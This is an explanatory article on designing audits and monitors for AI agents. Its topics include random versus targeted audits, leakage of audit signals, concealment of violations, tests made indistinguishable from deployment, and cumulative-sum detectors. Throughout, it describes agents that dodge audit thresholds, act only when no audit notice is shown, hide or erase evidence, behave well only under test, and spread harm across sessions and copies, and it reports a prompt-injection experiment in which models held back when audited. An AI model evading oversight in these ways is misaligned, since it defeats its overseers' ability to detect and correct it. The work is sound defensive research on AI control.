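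The number of targeted reviews was harder to control. As training changed the model, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the fixed threshold selected 8.2% of answers instead of 5%, while random audits stayed at the planned rate. The same drift in the example service would increase targeted reviews from 400 a day to 656, more than the whole review budget. The service would then have to raise its threshold or let a backlog build up.

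Wang and colleagues also looked for bunching, in what they believe is the first use of the method on this kind of training. With targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%). With random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess at the same place was 0.1%. The difference is 3.6 percentage points (interval −0.2 to 7.6), so chance could explain it. If the effect is real, it was local, because the share of answers above the threshold rose during training and large-scale avoidance would have lowered it.

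These were small models, and the audits checked the quality of their answers rather than misconduct. The model also had only 600 steps to adapt. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to avoid the threshold more thoroughly, which would reduce the advantage of targeted audits.

### Fixing the rate or adjusting it

A service could also watch what agents do each day and then decide how many audits to run. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares this adaptive approach with a policy fixed in advance. In the paper's model, people applying for a payment, such as a social benefit, may claim more than they are entitled to, and an agency sets an audit probability for each size of claim. If several patterns of behaviour are stable, the model uses the one worst for the agency.

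In one example, half the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone caught claiming 2 falsely pays a penalty of 4. If the audit rate is *p*, a claimant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4*p* on average from a false claim and 1 from an honest one, so the critical audit rate is 25%. When the rate rises from just below 25% to just above it, everyone switches from claiming 2 to claiming honestly, and the agency's payoff per claimant jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. At exactly 25%, false and honest claims are worth the same and everyone entitled to 1 may cheat, so the agency should set the rate slightly higher.

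If the agency can run as many audits as it is willing to pay for, adapting its audit rates to the claims it receives works no better than using the best fixed rates. This result holds only if penalties rise at most in proportion to payments. It also assumes that every audit reveals the truth and that the agency knows how many people are entitled to each payment. It therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting when the defender is still learning about its adversaries.

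A limited budget creates a different problem, because the audit rate falls as more people claim the higher payment. Suppose there are 1,000 claimants. When everyone is honest, only 500 claim the higher payment, and slightly more than 125 audits are enough to deter false claims. But if all 1,000 claim it, 125 audits cover only 12.5% of them, and cheating pays. Universal honesty and universal cheating are therefore both stable. Das and colleagues prove that with a budget of 250 audits or fewer, no audit rule can eliminate the outcome in which everyone cheats.

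An AI service faces this risk if it runs many copies of one model, because the copies may all change their behaviour at once. Ninety audits a day cover 12.5% of 720 high-stakes actions, but if agents start taking 1,440 such actions a day, the same audits cover only 6.25%, just when the service most needs them. The service should therefore commit to an audit rate instead of a number of audits, and decide in advance where the extra reviews will come from. It could, for example, move 90 reviews from targeted to random checks, or hold back high-stakes actions once there are more than the auditors can cover at that rate.

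### A cheap check before the expensive one

Much of the difficulty so far comes from the small number of human reviews. A cheaper first check can make them go further. Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, study a defender who first investigates some targets at low cost, looking for clues, and then decides which to audit. The attacker knows this strategy in advance. Suppose the defender investigates a target with probability *x*, and an investigation finds a clue in a share *a* of violations. If the defender audits every target with a clue, and audits the others at a rate *y*, the chance that a violation gets an audit is

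*xa* + (1 − *xa*)*y*.

Liu and Shen show that when the decision to audit a target depends only on that target's own clue, an optimal strategy includes always auditing targets with a clue. In their simulations, even a small budget for initial investigations helped the defender considerably.

Suppose the example service has software that finds a clue in 50% of violations and, by mistake, in 1% of honest actions. The service runs the software on 10,000 actions a day, picked at random from a group of 40,000. The mistakes alone produce about 100 clues, enough to use up the 100 human audits. Each violation in the group now has a 12.5% chance of being audited, so the same number of audits covers 50 times as many actions as before.

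But this depends on whether the 50% applies to the violations an adversary would choose. If the adversary finds a kind of violation that leaves no clue, *a* falls to zero and only *y* remains. The service should therefore reserve some audits for actions that show no clue.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a two-stage monitor for AI agents. The monitor first checks each action the agent is about to take, along with its previous actions, against simple rules. If a rule applies, a language model reads the recent history and judges whether the action is harmful. The same language model had earlier improved the rules and its own instructions over five rounds, using mistakes on separate examples.

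The researchers tested the monitor on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Audits per run | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 8.15 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Original rules | 6.64 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Improved rules and instructions | 2.33 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The improved version used 69% less text processing than auditing every action. It detected 59 of the 81 unsafe runs, while the full audit detected 66. It missed ten of those 66 but caught three others. In five of the ten misses, the rules skipped the action that mattered. In the other five, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. The improved version's lower false-alarm rate may not be reliable, since the same version flagged 24.2% of safe runs in an earlier validation test.

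Auditing more of the skipped actions could help only with the first five missed runs. The improved rules skip about 5.8 actions per run that a full audit would cover. Auditing a random tenth of these would add about 0.6 audits per run, and the total would still be 64% lower than with a full audit. The extra audits would probably catch no more than one of the five missed runs, but over thousands of runs the developers would learn from them what kinds of action the rules were missing.

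The monitor also had an easier task than it would against an adversary, because the agents in the recorded runs had never encountered its rules and couldn't adapt to them. If an agent had learned which actions the rules skip and could do its damage with those, only the random audits could detect it, and the detection rate for a single harmful action would be at most 10%.

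## Keeping the audit draw and the records out of the agent's reach

Random audits work against an adversarial agent that knows the rest of the policy only if the audit draw stays hidden until the agent can no longer cancel or change its action. An agent that notices a sign of an audit before then can save the violation for later.

An agent can exploit even an unreliable sign that an action is being audited. Suppose the service audits 12.5% of its high-stakes actions, the deterrent rate in the main example, and some side effect of the audits appears in 90% of audited actions and 10% of the others. An agent that commits violations only when the side effect is absent can still use 80% of its opportunities, and the chance that a violation is audited falls from 12.5% to about 1.6%, far too low to deter it.

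### Measuring leakage

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, measure leakage by comparing what an agent sees in audited and unaudited cases before its action is final. This view includes notices, replies from tools and anything else the agent can read. For any set *S* of possible views, let *P*₁(*S*) be the probability that the agent's view falls in *S* when there is an audit, and *P*₀(*S*) the probability when there is none. Leakage is the total-variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference that any set produces:

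*D* = max [*P*₀(*S*) − *P*₁(*S*)].

*D* is 0 if audits make no difference to what the agent sees and 1 if the agent can always tell whether an action is audited. In the example above, the sign is absent from 90% of unaudited actions and 10% of audited ones, so *D* is 0.8.

Leakage makes audit results misleading. A defender who wants to know how often an agent commits violations can use the rate among audited cases, *μ*₁, as an estimate. If the rate among unaudited cases is *μ*₀ and the audit rate is *p*, the true overall rate is *pμ*₁ + (1 − *p*)*μ*₀. Subtracting the estimate leaves a bias of

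(1 − *p*)(*μ*₀ − *μ*₁).

The agent can base its decision only on what it sees, so in effect it chooses a set of views in which to commit the violation. The difference *μ*₀ − *μ*₁ therefore can't exceed *D*, and the worst-case bias is

(1 − *p*)*D*.

An agent reaches this worst case if it commits a violation whenever its view is more likely without an audit than with one. The agent in the example does this. It commits violations in 80% of cases while the audits suggest 10%, and the difference of 70 percentage points is 0.875 × 0.8. (All this assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. Missed violations add a further error.)

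Zhu and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which an agent summarises a user's emails. One email contains an attacker's instruction to forward a security code unless an audit notice is present. The service audits 20% of episodes (complete runs of the task) and shows a notice in each audited episode, so *D* is 1. In a simulation of 500 episodes, the agent forwarded the code in 79.2%, but the estimated violation rate was 0%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.1%.

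### Why more audits don't repair the estimate

Raising the audit rate *p* reduces the worst-case bias only in proportion to 1 − *p*. If *D* is 1, the defender has to audit 95% of episodes to reduce the bias to 5 percentage points. Collecting more episodes at the same audit rate doesn't reduce the bias. It only narrows the margin of error, which makes the defender more confident in a wrong estimate.

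Very small leaks matter when violations are rare. In the example service, a year of clean random audits seemed to show that there were at most about ten violations below the threshold a day. If *D* were 0.001, an agent could commit about 100 a day without any of them ever being audited.

Better statistics can't solve this, because an honest agent and one that avoids audits can produce identical audit results. If the system's design guarantees that *D* is at most *δ*, the defender can add (1 − *p*)*δ* to its upper bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only audited cases can do better.

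### A real model and an audit notice

The same researchers tested whether a real model would use an audit notice in this way. They gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, office tasks with an attacker's instructions hidden in the material. They used 136 combinations of task and attack in which the model had carried out the attack in an earlier screening. When the attacker's instructions said to hold back on seeing an audit notice, the model carried out the attack in 67.6% of runs without a notice and 54.4% of runs with one. The drop was similar in gpt-4o-mini. Two other models carried out the attacks too rarely for the researchers to test the effect.

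The notice revealed every audit, so *D* was 1, but the model took only partial advantage of it. Across all 560 combinations, the model carried out the attack in 22.1% of runs without a notice and 14.6% with one. Zhu and colleagues resampled these results to see how the audit rate affects the estimate.

| Audit rate | Bias | Margin of error after 4,000 episodes | Episodes before the upper bound falls below the true rate |
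|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 points | 8.0 points | About 4,900 |
| 20% | 6.0 points | 3.6 points | About 1,600 |
| 50% | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | About 1,500 |

More frequent audits reduced the bias, but they reduced the margin of error faster, so the upper bound fell below the actual attack rate sooner. In a live run of 4,000 episodes with a 20% audit rate, the final upper bound was 19.0%, but the model attacked in 20.5% of episodes. When the audits were silent, the bound stayed above the actual rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the run, and the test they had planned in advance gave a weaker result.

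The researchers state that they have not established that a model would exploit leakage spontaneously. When the attacker's instructions didn't mention the notice, attacks fell from 83.1% to 75.7%, which is only suggestive given how many comparisons they made. The models were small, and they could not learn from one episode to the next because each started afresh.

If only audited cases carry a notice, the audits will understate the violation rate, whether the notice helps an attacker or simply encourages good behaviour. A service can still announce that audits happen, provided the notice appears on every action or at random, independently of which actions are drawn for audit.

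### Hiding the draw

The safest remedy is to make the draw after the action is final. The example service could let an action finish, store a complete record of it, and only then have software decide whether to send the record to a reviewer. Nothing the agent saw before then could depend on the decision.

Sometimes this is impossible because a privacy rule may forbid storing the data that a reviewer needs, or the action itself may change that data. The audit then has to run alongside the agent's work without affecting anything the agent can see, which is difficult. On a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, silent audits changed neither the monitor's decisions nor its recorded replies, but side effects still revealed the audits almost perfectly (*D* of at least 0.99). Masking the side effects reduced the leakage but didn't reliably eliminate it. The researchers don't claim that their monitor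 is typical.

Making a fresh draw for every action, instead of one for the whole task, also helps because an early hint then doesn't reveal whether later actions will be audited. In simulations against a scripted adversary, fresh draws kept the upper bound valid even after 100,000 probes.

Separate draws measure the share of actions that are violations, not the share of tasks that contain one, so an agent can lower the measured share by adding harmless actions. The defender can correct for this by multiplying the measured share by the average number of actions per task. In a simulation with violations in 30% of tasks, the corrected upper bound stayed at about 35% no matter how many harmless actions the agent added.

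Some services raise the audit rate for agents with a suspicious history. If the rule for choosing audits uses only information that the agent also has, the agent can predict when it will be audited. The rule therefore needs a random element generated from a secret key, and the service must store that key where the agent can't read it.

### Testing for leaks

A defender controls the draw, so it can look for leaks before an adversary finds them. In a paired test, it runs the same action twice from the same starting state, once with an audit and once without, and records everything the agent could see. If the two records differ in 2% of pairs, *D* is at most about 2%, subject to sampling error. If they never differ in 1,000 pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on *D* is about 0.3%.

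Some measurements vary a little on every run, so exact comparison is useless. The defender can instead train a classifier to guess which runs had an audit, then test it on new runs, half of them audited. If the classifier guesses correctly on a fraction *a* of the new runs, *D* is at least 2*a* − 1. For example, accuracy of 75% means *D* is at least 0.5. Accuracy of 50% proves little, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

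In the example service, a *D* of 0.3% could hide about 300 violations a day, so 1,000 matching pairs offer little reassurance. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take about 30,000 pairs. The result also covers only the behaviour the defender tested, and an agent may find other behaviour that makes audits easier to notice. Paired tests are good at exposing a faulty design, but a draw made after the action is final needs much less testing.

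### What a later audit can't prevent

An audit can't recall an email that has already been sent, so when an action could cause harm that nobody can undo, the service needs to check it beforehand. If the service checks every action of that kind, there is no random draw to leak. Later audits can still estimate the violation rate and deter agents that respond to the prospect of a penalty.

They can do neither if the agent has destroyed the evidence. Gans and Holden focus on this possibility, which Zhu and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

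### Why the remaining violations are better hidden

In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to spend concealing the unauthorised one. The provider commits to random audits and sets the penalties. Stronger auditing stops some violations but gives agents that still commit them more reason to hide them. The chance of catching a remaining violation can therefore fall as the audit rate rises.

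Suppose concealing a violation reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3 and lowers the detection probability *d* from 0.8 to 0.2. As in the main example, the agent gains 1 from a violation but loses 10 if a reviewer catches it (the gain itself plus a penalty of 9). Concealment then reduces the agent's expected loss by 6*p*, so it becomes worthwhile once the audit rate *p* exceeds 5%. Raising the audit rate from 3% to 10% therefore lowers the share of violations that reviewers catch from 2.4% to 2%, because the agent starts hiding them.

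The extra audits still deter some violations. An agent that gains only 0.25 from a violation would commit it at an audit rate of 3% but not at 10%. But when catches fall, the defender can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better concealment. Gans and Holden add that each remaining violation can do more harm.

### When rare audits are enough

Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn the audit draw before it acts, and the provider must be able to set penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward.

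To find the audit rate needed, the defender divides the agent's net gain from each way of committing the violation by the probability that an audit would still detect it. The defender then divides the largest result by what a caught agent loses. In the example, the open violation gives 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the concealed one gives 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. With a loss of 10, the audit rate has to be 35%, rather than the 12.5% needed for the open violation alone. If the provider could raise the loss to 3,500, a rate of 0.1% would be enough.

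If the agent can erase all the evidence for 0.3, even an audit of every action would find nothing. The calculation then divides 0.7 by zero, so no penalty or audit rate is high enough to deter the agent.

Large penalties also fail if the agent can learn the draw. Suppose learning it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent then commits the violation only when there is no audit, so it avoids the penalty and its average payoff is 1 − *p* − 0.2, where *p* is the audit rate. Deterring it takes an audit rate of 80%, however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden conclude that combining rare audits with severe penalties is the approach most vulnerable to agents that look for the draw.

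### When the evidence can be erased

Where these conditions fail, the defender has to preserve better evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from a violation. Better evidence starts with records the agent has no permission to change. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks each action before it runs and creates a record as a by-product. This adds less than 10 milliseconds of delay.

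The service can make these records tamper-evident by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the service should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. It should also count missing records as a finding, because an agent could otherwise keep its cases out of the statistics by making them unreadable. These measures don't cover actions that bypass the recording system, so the service should also close off routes that it doesn't log.

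Credit for stopping reduces the net gain from a violation. On a task with no legitimate solution, an agent that earns nothing by stopping has no reason to stop if the most it can lose is the task's reward. Gans and Holden argue that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in this position, since they expected disqualification at worst. In the example, an agent that can erase the evidence by giving up 0.3 still nets 0.7, so the credit for stopping would have to exceed 0.7. Credit that large may teach the agent to decline tasks it could have solved, but making concealment harder would allow a smaller credit.

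An agent that already faces the maximum penalty has nothing more to lose by continuing to misbehave. Leniency for agents that confess may encourage disclosure, but it also weakens the deterrent against the original violation. Gans and Holden find that an additional penalty for continuing can resolve this conflict, provided that the agent must give up enough to continue without leaving evidence.

### Whether the agent has to want anything

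These results are theoretical and assume an agent that understands the audit rule, compares its options and picks the best one. Real AI models may not behave this way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its actions, and that an agent using the provider's computers may use none of its own resources to conceal what it does. Some common training methods also cancel out the size of a penalty, which undermines the assumption that a provider can make penalties as large as it likes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that there is too little evidence to treat language models as the agents of economics textbooks.

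In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that the designer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do. The designer has to rely on the fact that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks.

The prediction about concealment may hold even if the system doesn't want anything. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a training penalty as a form of natural selection. In the model, penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can restore honest work on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, training replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment lowers the payoff by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating has a higher payoff than honest work. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, doesn't always lead to concealment.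 Both measures fit Gans and Holden's advice to make violations less profitable.

Hochberg also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor finds fewer and fewer violations while the independent monitor finds as many as before, the system has probably learned to hide them.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often models that cheated on programming tests clearly explained to the user that the tests contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 did so in 84% of its cheating episodes, GPT-5.6 in 27% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none. Kimi K3 cheated about as often as a Qwen model, so being open with the user doesn't necessarily mean cheating less. A defender should therefore measure cheating and concealment separately.

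Severe penalties may also favour systems that only appear to comply, because a monitor sometimes penalises honest behaviour by mistake, while a system that is good at looking honest may avoid penalties altogether. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds this effect in an evolutionary model when penalties are too severe. Under some conditions in the model, no level of penalty favours genuine compliance.

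### Tests that look like real use

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer that can't punish an agent and can only test it and decide whether to deploy it. The tests are worthless if the agent recognises them, because a misaligned agent will behave well during testing and misbehave once deployed. The developer therefore makes tests and real use look identical, and erases the agent's memory between them.

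A misaligned agent then faces a dilemma. If it always behaves well, it gets deployed but never does what it wants. If it always misbehaves, it never gets deployed. Its best option is to behave well with some probability *x* each time. Suppose misbehaving in real use gives it a gain of *R*, behaving well in real use gives it a loss of 1, and staying undeployed gives it 0. If the developer runs *N* tests and deploys only an agent that passes all of them, the agent's average payoff is

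*x*ᴺ[*R*(1 − *x*) − *x*],

which is highest at

*x* = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)).

The table shows the results for *R* = 4.

| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then misbehaving in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

More tests make the agent more careful, but never by enough to offset the extra tests. The few misaligned agents that pass behave well most of the time afterwards, because they still can't tell that the task is real.

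Chen and colleagues show that this can work even if the agent gets clues about where it is, as long as every clue that might appear in real use also appears in some tests. If the most telling clue appears in 1% of tests, and an agent with *R* = 4 misbehaves at least 20% of the time when it sees the clue, each test has at least a 0.2% chance of exposing the agent. About 1,500 tests would then expose it with 95% probability. But if a clue appears only in real use, the agent can wait for that clue before misbehaving, and no number of tests will expose it.

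A developer that can't erase the agent's memory could randomise the number of tests instead. If it picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, a misaligned agent does best to misbehave at the first opportunity, and the developer catches it 99% of the time. But the developer has to deploy the agent untested whenever it draws a zero, and a developer with serious doubts about the agent would be tempted to test it anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that if the developer can't commit to its testing policy, testing an agent that remembers the tests is no better than not testing it. If the developer can erase the agent's memory, it can screen out misaligned agents without that commitment.

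The theory covers only tasks that a developer can simulate convincingly and grade correctly, which may exclude long projects with real customers. It also leaves out what happens after a failed test. A misaligned agent might take more risks if it expected the developer to replace it with another agent with the same goals. And an agent that can't tell tests from real tasks may do damage because it mistakes a real task for a test.

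Uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to investigate. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses fake passwords that defenders plant to catch intruders. Suppose an intruder gains 1 from using a real password and loses 4 from using a fake one. The defender must make at least 20% of the passwords fake to remove the intruder's expected gain from trying one. But a reliable way to tell real from fake is worth more to the intruder at 20% than at any other share. It is worth 0.8 there, compared with 0.4 if 10% were fake and 0.5 if half were.

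The same reasoning applies to an agent that is unsure whether it is being tested, so a developer should find out how easily the agent could check. Gans shows that making checking easier can reduce the number of intruders who use fake passwords without reducing attacks on real ones. Likewise, if agents fail fewer tests, they may have become better at recognising tests.

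## Limiting the harm that can be done below the threshold

Random audits, announcements and realistic tests aim to prevent or catch violations. A defender can also assume that an adversary knows the threshold and always stays below it, and work out how much harm it could still do. If that harm is small, keeping the threshold secret matters much less.

### Measuring undetected harm

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have studied this problem closely. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who feeds false readings to a plant's controller. A detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the reading it receives differs too much from the prediction. The attacker knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and keeps every difference just small enough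 to avoid an alarm.

Detection rates are useless for comparing detectors against this attacker because they are all zero. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker makes smaller changes that do less damage to the plant, but the detection rate stays at zero. Urbina and colleagues therefore compare detectors by the largest change an undetected attacker can make per unit of time and the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less harm for the same frequency of false alarms. The researchers avoid percentages for false alarms because a rate of 0.1% sounds low but would mean 100 false alarms a day in a service that checks 100,000 actions a day.

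*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also accepts that some attacks will escape any detector, and looks for the design that minimises the damage they can do.

To apply the measure to an AI service, suppose the monitor gives each action risk points in proportion to the harm it could do. A score based only on suspicion would not work, because two equally suspicious actions can differ a thousandfold in harm.

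### What memory changes

Suppose the service stops any action that scores more than 10 points of harm and ignores the scores of earlier actions. An adversary whose actions each score exactly 10 can do 10,000 points of harm in 1,000 actions.

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, also remembers small amounts. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running total *S*, and after an action with score *z* the new total is

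max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*),

where *k* is an allowance for normal activity. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes an alarm level *h*. To avoid an alarm over *n* actions, an adversary has to keep the sum of its scores to at most

*h* + *nk*.

With an allowance of 1 point per action and an alarm level of 50, an adversary can accumulate at most 1,050 points over 1,000 actions without triggering the alarm. It can use up the 50 points once, and after that it can average only 1 point per action.

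| Actions | Limit of 10 per action | Running total only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 51 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,050 | 10,050 |

The running total is the weaker limit for the first few actions, so a service should use both limits. An agent that has to keep up its ordinary work can do even less harm. If that work averages 0.8 points per action, it uses 800 of the 1,050 points over 1,000 actions and leaves 250 for violations.

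### Detectors with and without memory

Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. Without memory, the detector could prevent a spill only at thresholds so low that they caused a large number of false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. (That figure is rough, because the run without attacks lasted eight hours and would have contained only about three false alarms.)

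Memory also helped with data from a working water facility in the United States. It helped in a simulated power grid too, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) compared two detectors on a small device with two heaters. They set both detectors to have the same average time between false alarms, assuming normally distributed errors. An undetected attacker raised the temperature of one heater by about 18 °C when the detector had no memory, but by only 3.6 °C when the detector kept a weighted average of past errors.

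The advantage of memory was much smaller in a simulated chemical reactor. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated that an attacker could do 1.28 times as much harm against a detector without memory as against one with it. The ratio was this low partly because they set the allowance at twice the minimum. By their formula, an allowance close to the minimum would have given a ratio of about 1.8. They also used the square of the error as the score, so a tenfold difference in permitted scores would mean only about a threefold difference in harm. A service therefore can't assume that it will get the example's tenfold gain with its own scores.

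CUSUM may not be the best detector with memory. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports a higher detection rate for a newer method and warns that CUSUM may do worse when errors aren't normally distributed. A monitor's scores probably won't be normally distributed. But a higher detection rate doesn't show that the newer method allows less undetected harm.

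Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker has to know the current running total to exploit CUSUM fully, and that the total depends on everything since the detector started. This gives little protection in the example, because an adversary that doesn't know its total can still do 1,000 of the 1,050 points of harm by keeping every score at 1, which stops the total from rising.

An adversary that uses the extra 50 points may reveal itself. In Umsonst and Sandberg's experiment, the detector's output stayed almost exactly at the threshold during the attack, which an operator looking at a graph would have noticed. An AI service could similarly review agents whose totals stay just below 50.

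### The price of a low allowance

A lower allowance leaves less room for harm, but it has to exceed the average score of honest actions. Murguia and Ruths prove that if it does, the running total stays bounded on average. When they set the allowance 5% too low in a simulation without resets, the total kept climbing even though nobody was attacking.

Suppose honest actions in the example service average 1.2 points and the allowance is 1. The total rises by an average of 0.2 per action and passes 50 about every 250 actions. At 100,000 actions a day, that produces about 400 false alarms a day, enough to use up all the targeted reviews. Each alarm may also take longer to review, because the cause is a series of actions rather than one.

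Some false alarms occur by chance even when the allowance is high enough. The table uses a standard approximation for independent honest scores with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Allowance | Alarm level | False alarms | Most undetected harm in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | About 58 a day | 950 |
| 1 | 25 | About 230 a day | 1,025 |
| 1 | 50 | About 14 a day | 1,050 |
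| 1 | 100 | About one every 11 days | 1,100 |

Over many actions, the alarm level affects undetected harm only slightly but affects false alarms greatly. Murguia and Ruths found that such approximations can be inaccurate, so a real service should use their numerical method or test its settings on past data.

Different jobs need different allowances. An honest agent that maintains databases may average 3 points, so an allowance of 1 would set off constant alarms. But if the service calculates each agent's allowance from its recent behaviour, an adversary can raise its own allowance by slowly increasing its scores. It is safer to base the allowance on the job and on the scores of other agents that do it.

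Better predictions of honest behaviour also make a lower allowance possible. In the water plant studied by Urbina and colleagues, an attacker needed over five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment against their best model of the plant, and less than three against simpler ones. If an AI monitor could recognise which risky actions a task requires, honest scores might average 0.4 instead of 0.8. With the same margin of 0.2, the allowance would be 0.6 and the maximum undetected harm in 1,000 actions would fall to 650.

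### Choosing the alarm level

Some adversaries don't try to stay undetected. They do as much damage as they can before an alarm stops them, and the alarm level then determines how long they have. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, calculate the best level against an attacker who knows it and picks the worst time to strike. The defender's loss over *T* periods is

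*C* × *FP*(*h*) × *T* + *D*(*h*),

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm, *FP*(*h*) the false-alarm rate and *D*(*h*) the damage from the worst possible attack before detection. Raising *h* lowers the first term and increases the second. To find the best level, the defender computes the worst attack for each possible detection delay and picks the delay with the smallest loss.

Suppose the example service is attacked once a day, and each action in the attack does 5 points of harm. Each action adds 4 to the running total, so an alarm level of 50 stops the attack at the thirteenth action, after 65 points of harm. A false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time.

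| Alarm level | False alarms a day | Harm before the alarm | Daily loss at $10 a point | Daily loss at $200 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 230 | 35 points | $4,950 | $11,600 |
| 50 | 14 | 65 points | $930 | $13,280 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 130 points | About $1,300 | About $26,000 |

When a point of harm costs $10, the best of the three levels is 50. At $200, a level of 25 is worth the extra false alarms, if there are enough reviewers to handle them.

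Ghafouri and colleagues extend this to systems in which the possible damage changes over time, such as a water network with busy and quiet hours. The defender lowers the detection threshold when an attack would do most harm and raises it later, accounting for the cost of each change. In their simulations, this worked better than a fixed threshold. Even an attacker who knows the schedule finds the detector least sensitive only when less damage is possible. An AI service could similarly lower its monitor's threshold during a software release or a large transfer of money.

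According to *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018), Laszka and colleagues found similar evidence in e-mail filtering, where optimal thresholds can lead to substantially lower losses than naive ones. The paper also describes a study in which randomly changing the threshold could force attackers to use less efficient attacks. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) applies random switching to cases where the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. In the example, switching the alarm level between 25 and 50 would save at most 25 points out of 1,050 against a patient adversary.

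### Adversaries that accept some alarms

The limit of 1,050 points holds only if an alarm ends the adversary's activity. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) considers an attacker who sets off alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. The alarm rate looks normal to the operator, and the detector doesn't limit the size of the changes that cause those alarms, so the possible harm has no upper bound.

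An AI service has this problem if its reviewers get used to dismissing alarms. Even careful reviewers who recognise 80% of violations will clear one in five, and a CUSUM detector normally resets its running total to zero after an alarm. The service should hold any action that scores above 10 points until a reviewer approves it. It should reset the total only when the reviewer has found an innocent explanation for the high scores.

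### Adding up sessions, accounts and copies

A running total limits harm only if it follows the adversary. If it restarts with every session, an adversary that splits 1,000 actions into 100 sessions of ten can do 60 points of harm in each, or 6,000 in all. With *m* separate totals, the limit becomes

*mh* + *nk*,

so every new identity brings a fresh 50 points. If each identity performs only one action, the running total adds nothing to the limit of 10 points per action.

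US banks have a rule against this kind of splitting. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they were made by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day, counting deposits and withdrawals separately. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches in one day, it must therefore report a $12,000 deposit.

Because the rule covers transactions made on somebody's behalf, a person can't avoid it by sending three friends to the bank if the bank knows whose money it is. An AI service can likewise keep one total for all accounts with the same owner or payment method, and for all copies of a model working on the same job.

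The bank's total resets each day, so customers can avoid reports by spreading deposits just below the limit over several days. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a detector that sums the most recent scores in a sliding window, a compromise between no memory and CUSUM. The length of the window matters a lot. A limit of 60 points in any ten actions allows 6,000 points over 1,000 actions, while a limit of 150 in any 100 allows 1,500. A sliding window also prevents an adversary from using up one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after.

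A shared total can miss harm concentrated in one copy of a model. Suppose 100 copies perform ten actions each. Together they could do 6,000 points of harm under separate totals, but only 1,050 under a shared total. If 99 of them are honest and average 0.8 points per action, they leave about 258 points of the shared total unused. The remaining copy could then score 10 on every action and do 100 points of harm, compared with 60 under its own total. The service should therefore keep both kinds of total.

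### Accounts that the service can't link

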